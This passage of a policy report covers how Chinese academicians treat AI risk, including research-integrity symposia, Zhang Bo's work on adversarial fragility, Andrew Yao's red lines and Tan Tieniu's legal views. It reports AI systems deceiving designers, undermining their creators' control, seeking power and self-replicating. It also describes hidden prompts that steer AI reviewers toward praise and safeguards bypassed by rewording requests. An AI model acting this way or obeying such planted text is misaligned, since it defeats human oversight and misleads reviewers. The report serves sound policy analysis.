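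The next symposium, held in Beijing on 26 September 2025, was entirely about research integrity in the age of AI. More than 70 people took part, according to CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Hu argued there that tools for detecting AI-generated text were falling behind the tools that generate it, and that ordinary plagiarism checks were becoming less effective. Hu had already worried in the March interview about graduate students writing their papers with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and had noted that the students saw it as a convenience. Hu also complained that few science and engineering courses taught ethics and that universities lacked people to teach it.

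Mei Hong said AI makes old kinds of fraud worse because it produces text quickly, which makes cheating easier, and because the text is so well organised and grammatical that reviewers struggle to spot it. Mei also described problems that plagiarism rules do not cover. If a model generates a false claim, it is unclear whether the researcher who repeats it has made an honest mistake. Some researchers had also hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to write only positive comments. Mei proposed more research on how AI affects integrity, training for scientists and international agreement on the rules.

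Tan Tieniu was concerned that if false AI-generated material enters the scientific literature undetected, later researchers may build on it, and thought the long-term damage could be serious. Tan called AI both an Aladdin's lamp and a Pandora's box, and wanted rules and education to accompany better technology. The academicians' 2024 proposals had already included a text on AI content polluting human knowledge, so this concern now appears in both the Divisions' advisory work and their ethics work.

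The 2025 symposium dealt mostly with people misusing AI. Some of the problems come from the systems themselves, since models invent facts unprompted, and hidden instructions work only because AI reviewers follow text that they should only assess. But the speakers treated these as problems of honesty and responsibility in science. CASAD's account doesn't mention AI systems that escape human control or help people build weapons. Others in Chinese science were concerned about those dangers, as the initiative by 16 scientific societies showed seven months later. The committee probably chose its subject because it usually deals with the conduct of scientists.

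The second international symposium was scheduled for November 2026 in Haikou, with Hainan Medical University among the organisers. CASAD's *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026) announced it in September without giving a theme, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place or covered AI.

### The 2018 statement and its lack of an AI equivalent

On 26 November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. The Divisions' ethics committee soon issued a public statement opposing the clinical use of gene editing on human embryos. The committee took this position as a body, unlike the views expressed in the Bulletin's papers or in speeches at a symposium.

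Neither Hu's 2025 description of the committee's work nor CASAD's accounts of the symposia mention an equivalent on AI. A lack of expertise would not explain the absence. The project numbers suggest that the Divisions commissioned their gene-editing study in 2017 and their AI study a year later, so the committee had researchers working on both subjects early on.

The gene-editing case was also much easier to judge. A single scientist had carried out a known experiment, and the authorities quickly opposed it and opened an investigation. AI harms more often come from commercial products with many developers and users, in an industry the state wants to grow. A committee that mainly oversees academicians' conduct has less reason to intervene there, and criticising a leading Chinese company would be harder than condemning an experiment officials had already rejected. The eight reminders of 2024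 are probably the closest the Academy has come to such a statement, but they came from its research integrity committee and cover only the use of AI in research.

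## What individual academicians say about AI risk

Academicians have said far more about the dangers of AI in their own names than the Divisions have as a body. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and academician, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which includes a notice that contributors speak only for themselves. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao signed, has a similar notice. Both documents list Yao under a university or research institute, not the Academy. On their English website, the Divisions themselves put news of what academicians say at outside events under "Member Activities".

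An academician's personal statement does not commit the Divisions, but the title of academician still lends it weight. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) introduces Yao as an academician before identifying him as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

### Zhang Bo and third-generation AI

Zhang Bo, who led the Divisions' study of the AI industry, has given the most technical account of what makes AI unsafe. It appears in *迈向第三代人工智能* (*Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, 2020), which he wrote with his Tsinghua University colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang.

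In the first generation of AI, programmers gave machines human knowledge as symbols and rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules drawn from 700,000 games between masters, and its makers tuned 6,000 parameters while masters played against it. People can follow such a program's reasoning because every symbol has a meaning. But they have to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and the approach works only where the rules are fixed and the information is complete, as in chess.

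The second generation learns from data. Training a neural network means searching for a function that turns each input x, such as a picture, into the right answer y:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer f(x) is, and training is meant to find the function with the smallest average error. In theory the result approaches the true relation between x and y, provided that the designers choose the network and the error measure independently of the data, the number of examples grows without limit, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data are always incomplete and noisy, so a network can do well on its training examples and fail badly on others.

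Zhang's group illustrates this with a photograph of the Alps. An image-recognition network identified it correctly with 94.39% confidence. The researchers then computed and added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network identified the altered picture as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

A second example, a network that recognised birds mainly by a small patch on the head, suggests why. It classified pictures of people, beer bottles and horses as birds if they contained a similar patch. It had learned fragments that recur in pictures of birds rather than what a bird consists of. Because these fragments do not correspond to human concepts, people cannot easily see what the network relies on or predict when it will fail.

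The third generation would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. The paper describes two ways to build it. One connects a network that processes sights and sounds to a separate system that reasons with symbols. Knowledge would guide the network from raw features to meaningful parts, such as a dog's head, legs and tail. The noisy picture of the Alps contains none of these, so a system that looked for them should be harder to fool and better able to explain its answer.

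The other approach keeps everything inside neural networks and tries to repair their faults. For example, researchers can train several networks to agree on the right answer but to differ in how they rank the wrong ones, which makes it harder for one altered picture to fool them all. The paper recommends pursuing both approaches, since neither is certain to work. It acknowledges that attackers soon break most new defences, and that machines answering multiple-choice questions about textbook diagrams did only slightly better than chance.

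*Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), an English version of the paper, repeats the central claim that neither approach can succeed alone. This claim has proved a poor forecast of what AI would be able to do. By April 2026, leading systems could finish in hours programming work that takes expert teams weeks, and outperformed PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems, according to a statement by Yao and other scientists in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). These systems are still mainly neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Many also run code or use proof-checking programs, which gives some support to Zhang's idea of combining learning with symbols, but the symbolic part is usually a tool the network uses rather than half of the system's design.

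The warning about fragility has held up much better. The same statement describes the safeguards in current models as fragile and says that people routinely bypass them. Rewording a forbidden request until a model answers it exploits much the same weakness as the noise in the Alps picture. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. This fragility matters more now than in 2020 because the models are much more capable.

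Zhang's group treats safety mainly as a matter of reliability and proposes better research as the remedy. In its paper, the group does not call for regulation or consider a system that understands its surroundings well but pursues harmful goals.

### Andrew Yao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao is worried about that kind of system. In July 2025, he told Jin that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, was arriving faster than expected, and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large model will behave.

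Yao voices his views on AI risk mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. He convened the first near Oxford in October 2023 with fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In their statement, quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they warned of a serious risk that future AI systems could escape human control altogether.

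In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
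- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The last line helps enforce the others, because a system that can deceive its testers can hide that it is dangerous. The signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. They proposed giving countries access to global markets only if their rules met common standards. They also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Two months later, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao wrote with Bengio, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others.

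The red lines left much undefined, including what counts as "unduly" or "substantially". In Venice in September 2024, the group concentrated on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed warning thresholds, set where a model comes close to a red line. Above them, a developer would have to give independent auditors a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to persuade other scientists that the system is safe. The signatories asked for this because tests alone give only a rough picture of a model. They also wanted states to prepare for emergencies together and to fund research on how to check one another's safety claims.

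By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the group had come to see loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. The signatories said some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could help verify. They also wanted developers to make systems safe by design instead of adding protections later.

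The fifth meeting, held in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with people misusing AI. The scientists expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and saw biological weapons as the next danger. They asked for legally binding tests before release, delays for models that proved too dangerous, and identity checks on users of the most capable systems. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures. They still warned about loss of control, which they described as a later risk that governments should prepare for now.

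Yao signed the first four statements, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, and the fifth, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). These are joint statements, so they show what Yao was willing to endorse but not which proposals Yao cares about most. They are not binding, although the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement. The only signatory of that statement listed under the Chinese Academy of Sciences is Zeng Yi, who works at one of the Academy's institutes, so this statement does not come from the Divisions either.

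### Tan Tieniu on law and responsibility

Tan Tieniu, who later co-wrote the Divisions' 2021 study of AI ethics, took a calmer view in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He was then deputy secretary-general of the Academy. He gave the lecture between 17 September 2018, when a conference it mentions opened, and 29 November, when an English translation appeared.

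The lecture in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is mostly about how China can become a leader in AI. The risks Tan mentions are mainly social and legal, including privacy, discrimination, traffic rules for driverless cars, who owns works made by AI, and whether an AI system could have legal standing as a person does. Tan also worries about waste, because local governments and investors were rushing into AI without understanding its limits. Academicians returned to that subject in 2024, when they advised the government on overinvestment in computing centres.

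Tan told the legislators that China was behind in AI law and risk management, and that this could hold back the technology. Tan presented regulation mostly as a condition for successful development, and asked for more research on legislation, suitable laws and regulations, and a robust and open system of supervision. Tan also wanted safety testing of AI products and studies of AI's effects on jobs, ethics, privacy and national security.

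Tan also thought that some people exaggerated the extreme risks. Tan listed as a misconception the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. Tan thought such ideas could harm the development of AI and wanted scientists to calm the public's fears. Tan argued that general AI was still at an early stage because existing systems did well at narrow tasks but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

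That was a reasonable description of AI in 2018, but the argument depended on limits that have since shrunk a great deal. Tan was rejecting a sensational prediction, not claiming that AI could never escape control. In the same lecture, Tan lists loss of control over security among AI's possible harms and says that development must be secure and controllable. The lecture is too old to show what Tan thinks of extreme risks now.

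At a conference on research integrity in Beijing on 7 December 2025, Tan said that researchers who use AI should bear the main responsibility for their work and that papers should disclose any use of AI in a standard way, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Academics Address Risks of AI Misuse* (2025). Tan also called for more training and for international agreement on norms, with China promoting its own standards. Tan had raised concerns about false AI-generated papers at the Divisions' symposium in September, and the December remarks added more definite duties for researchers.

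### Where the three differ

| | Zhang Bo | Andrew Yao | Tan Tieniu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Opaque systems that fail unexpectedly | Loss of human control, and attacks using AI | Legal and social harm, and careless use by researchers |
| Remedy | Designs that combine knowledge with data | Red lines, safety cases and international checks | Laws, supervision, disclosure and training |
| Who must act | AI researchers | Developers and governments | Legislators and users of AI |

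The three sets of proposals complement one another despite their differences. Yao's red lines need reliable tests, and Zhang's work explains why passing a test is weak evidence that an opaque model is safe. Without the added noise, the test on the Alps picture would have looked like an ordinary success. Better designs of the kind Zhang proposes would make testing easier, but laws and access controls would still be needed to stop people from asking a perfectly reliable system to help build a weapon.

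Tan disagrees with Yao's group mainly about responsibility. Tan's rules for researchers assume that a person decides what the AI does and can answer for it. This works well for a scientist who publishes false results from a chatbot, but less well for the systems described in the Shanghai statement, which act against their creators' wishes. For those systems, Yao's group would put the responsibility on developers before anyone uses them.

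### Personal routes into policy

A lecture like Tan's gives an academician direct access to leaders, which a consultative report may never provide. There is little evidence that the lecture changed the law. China later issued rules on AI ethics, but it had already promised such rules in its 2017 AI plan.

Experts also lecture to the Politburo at its study sessions. Xi Jinping led one on AI in the autumn of 2018, more than a year after the plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who found that leaders also use these sessions to send signals to lower officials and build agreement. An invitation to lecture may therefore mean that the leadership has already chosen a direction and wants an expert to explain it.

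Zheng Nanning, an academician of the Academy of Engineering, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the conference. So at least one scientist whom China's top leaders have consulted takes this risk seriously, though Zheng may not have raised it with them.

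Academicians have a more regular role on government committees. In November 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a strategic advisory committee for the new AI plan. Seventeen of its 27 members were academicians of the two academies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They included Zheng, Gao Wen and Mei Hong, but not Zhang Bo, Yao or Tan. One of the five members from industry described the committee's job as professional guidance, especially on developing China's AI industry.

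The committee's influence was probably modest. It began work four months after the plan came out, and Chinese media reported only one later event that all its members attended, in February 2019. Its chair, Pan Yunhe, is much more likely to have shaped the plan, through earlier work on "AI 2.0", the subject of Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). Pan seems to have been appointed to the committee in recognition of that influence.

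Academicians who are deputies to the National People's Congress, or members of the advisory conference that meets alongside it, can also submit their own proposals. The responsible ministry has to reply, so this route leaves a better record than a private briefing. But a reply does not show that the ministry acted on the proposal.

Yao's route to officials is more public. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, though this is the organisers' account and names no official. During the Shanghai dialogue, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts and described AI as a strategic priority for the city's development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

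Chinese officials now use similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, includes an official statement that people must be able to "press the stop button" at critical moments. Yao's dialogues may have kept this idea in officials' minds, but they did not introduce it, since China's ethical norms already included a right to stop AI systems in 2021, two years before the dialogues began.

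Experts have had more tangible success in building an institution. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading figures in the field created the China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2025, the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main public AI event.
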